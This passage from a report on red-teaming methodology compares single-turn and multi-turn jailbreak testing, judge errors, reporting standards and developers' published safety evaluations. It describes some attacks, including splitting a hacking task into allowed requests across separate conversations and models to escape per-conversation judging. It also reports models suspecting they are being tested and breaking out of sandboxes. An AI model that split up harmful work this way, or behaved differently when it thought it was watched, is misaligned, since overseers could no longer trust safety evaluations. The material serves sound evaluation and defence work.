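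With only 40 behaviours, the human arm can detect only large differences. Suppose people break 13 of the 40 and the program breaks 8, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If both break the same 7, people have 6 successes of their own and the program has 1. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. The human arm is more useful for finding kinds of attack that the programs never tried.

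Judge errors could also change the result. The multi-turn arm recorded 156 failures. If people reread a random 50 and find that the judge was right every time, as many as seven real successes could still remain among the 156. The tester should check recorded successes and failures separately in each arm, without telling the readers which arm a reply came from. (Removing the earlier messages to hide the arm would make some harmful replies impossible to judge, so readers may still be able to guess.)

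### What to report

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, and give six things that a reader needs before a safety score means much:

- which behaviours count as harmful
- what the attacker can see and change, including the conversation history
- how many attempts it gets and when it stops
- how the judge treats refusals and partial answers
- what the defence costs in usefulness and wrongly refused requests
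- which model version, standing instructions, output settings and tools the test used

For multi-turn attacks, they also ask testers to state the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts with a clean history, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the target has to complete the whole task.

For repeated attempts, they recommend choosing the budgets beforehand and reporting the results at each one. A tester might announce budgets of one, three and ten messages, then publish all three success rates for both kinds of attack. Otherwise the tester could too easily stop at the budget where the favoured attack has the largest lead. They also recommend reporting how varied the attempts were.

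The list needs some additions to show what an attack costs:

| Measure | What to record for each arm |
|---|---|
| Turns | The average and the maximum, separately for successes and failures |
| Restarts | How many new conversations the attacker opened, and how often it returned to an earlier turn |
| Target calls | Every message sent, including practice calls while training the attacker |
| Tokens and money | Input and output tokens for the target, attacker and judge, with prices and the date |
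| Hours | Time on failed attempts as well as successful ones, plus time spent designing attacks and checking replies |
| Judge agreement | Missed successes and false alarms against human labels |
| Harmfulness | The full spread of grades, as well as the share above a cut-off |

The spread of grades matters because the cut-off can change which attack does better, as it did for flattened prompts in the M2S study. A specialist should also grade a few of the answers on technical subjects.

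The reported hours have to include time spent on failed attacks, or strong defences will look quick to break, as in the Scale AI study. If nobody broke a defence, the hours are the most useful measure of attack effort, provided the report also includes the number of behaviours people attempted.

### What developers and institutes do now

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes several kinds of test:

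| Test | Attacker | Size or budget stated |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful requests | A fixed set of prompts | 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Multi-turn conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 playing a user with a written brief | 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, for influence operations |
| Trajectory Labs, hacking tasks | Outside red teamers | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests |
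| 10a Labs, hacking tasks | Manual and automated prompts | More than 6,700 prompts |
| Gray Swan, chat requests | A trained automated attacker | 100 harmful queries and 100 that could serve good or bad ends |

The first two tests leave out the extra protections that Anthropic uses in production, so they are closer to tests of safety tuning. The single-turn prompts are requests that are harmful or clearly break Anthropic's policy. The company doesn't present them as jailbreaks, so they are an easier test than the first arm of the design above. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 94.67% of them through the API with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and to 99.53% on Claude's consumer website, where it had one. The rate of harmful replies was about 11 times as high through the API, so any report should describe the setup.

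Anthropic also ran harmless prompts on the same subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% on the website. The weaker API result for harmful requests came mostly from questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the main request and then gave practical details intended to reduce harm. The company grades such replies strictly to find more possible failures, so a score of 94.67% doesn't mean the other 5.33% of replies were all dangerous.

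For the conversations, policy experts write the simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. This comes close to the adaptive multi-turn arm, but the method's description gives no turn limit or token count. Each subject also has its own marking scheme, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores between subjects.

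The 160 conversations about influence operations also contain less information than 160 separate behaviours would. Ten conversations from one scenario share a goal and tactics, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the test is as precise as one with about 43 independent conversations (160 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). A developer could get a more precise result with the same number of tokens by writing more scenarios and running each fewer times.

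Single-turn and multi-turn scores can differ widely, as they did in Anthropic's child safety tests. Without a system prompt, all five models compared gave harmless replies to at least 99.9% of single-turn requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% to 89% of conversations. Part of the gap arises because a conversation has several replies that could fail. But at Fable 5.1's single-turn failure rate of 0.1%, a conversation would need about 174 replies to bring the pass rate down to 84%. The rest of the gap could come from a real weakness in conversation or from harder requests and stricter marking. Running the conversation goals as single-turn requests under the same marking scheme would help to distinguish these explanations.

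Single-turn and multi-turn scores can also move in different directions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single-turn requests. In conversation, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests with a system prompt, but did worse than its predecessor in conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it without one.

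In Anthropic's outside tests of hacking tasks, red teamers attacked the whole system, including the protections around the model. The Trajectory Labs red teamers spent nearly four times as many hours as in the invented example and found no universal jailbreak or working attack using Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, they had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and four of those ten led to a working attack with help from a weaker model. In one of the four, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts in separate new conversations.

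A test that judges one conversation at a time would miss an attack spread across conversations and models, because the history that reveals its purpose exists only in the attacker's notes. This makes it neither a single-turn nor an ordinary multi-turn attack. To cover it, testers would have to judge everything the attacker obtained for a behaviour, across all the conversations and models used. They would also need to run the weaker model alone, since Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without help.

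Gray Swan's attacker got no useful information for any of the 100 harmful queries and some useful information for 2 of the other 100. By the same calculation as in the invented example, the true success rate on the harmful queries could plausibly be as high as 3% for that attacker and budget. A statement that testers "found nothing" is much more informative when the developer also gives the number of behaviours tested.

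Anthropic handled changes to at least one of its fixed tests sensibly. In a set of hacking tasks with an adaptive attacker, it removed two tasks, added seven, ran every model eight times, and retested three older models on the new set. Anthropic also reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it had updated its surveillance conversations to follow new threats, and it introduced a new set of conversations about elections in its card for Opus 5 the next month.

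AI companies publish less evidence about repeated attempts than about single ones. Ulurmak and Kurban looked for published results on ten models and found a single-attempt attack success rate for seven, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3, but a 100-attempt rate for only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They used estimates for the other eight. In another table, however, they mark only one of the 100-attempt figures as an estimate, so the exact count is doubtful. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gave success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also reported resistance to jailbreaks, but the two companies' methods differed enough that their figures are hard to compare.

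The UK AI Security Institute publishes how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. These times clearly measure human effort but not the success rate for ordinary behaviours, so they measure something different from most of the developer tests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A blunt harmful request from a standard list may look more like a test than a natural conversation does, in which case single-turn scores would make the model look safer than it is. Testers could report attack success separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning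 it.

The same release shows why wrongly blocked requests should be reported alongside attack results. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. To check that claim, a reader would need attack success rates for both versions under the same attacks and budget. The marking schemes used in safety tests can also be wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that the new models scored worse on some safety tests, but suspects that Fable 5.2 was often right and the marking scheme wrong.

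### How far cheap screening goes

Single-turn screening makes sense as a first test. At the prices above, one attempt at each of 200 behaviours costs about $5 including the judge, so a developer can screen every trial version of a model. Large fixed sets of prompts can also reveal small changes in particular languages or subjects that would be far too expensive to find with human testers. On small open models with ordinary safety tuning, good single-turn attacks succeed as often as most untrained multi-turn attacks, so screening will catch many weak models early.

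Passing a single-turn screen is a poor reason to skip multi-turn tests. A developer who tested conversations only on models that failed the screen could easily miss the weakness of a model like gpt-oss-20b, which resists single messages much better than conversations. Versions that pass the screen need the multi-turn test most, because they are the ones the developer is likely to release.

Leaving out automated conversations also saves little. In the invented example, they cost $91 for 200 behaviours, $22 more than giving a single-turn attacker the same number of messages. A developer can afford to run both kinds of automated attack on every serious candidate for release. Human testing is the expensive part, so it makes sense to save it for release candidates and major changes to safety tuning, and to set aside a few hours of it for behaviours that automated attacks failed to elicit.
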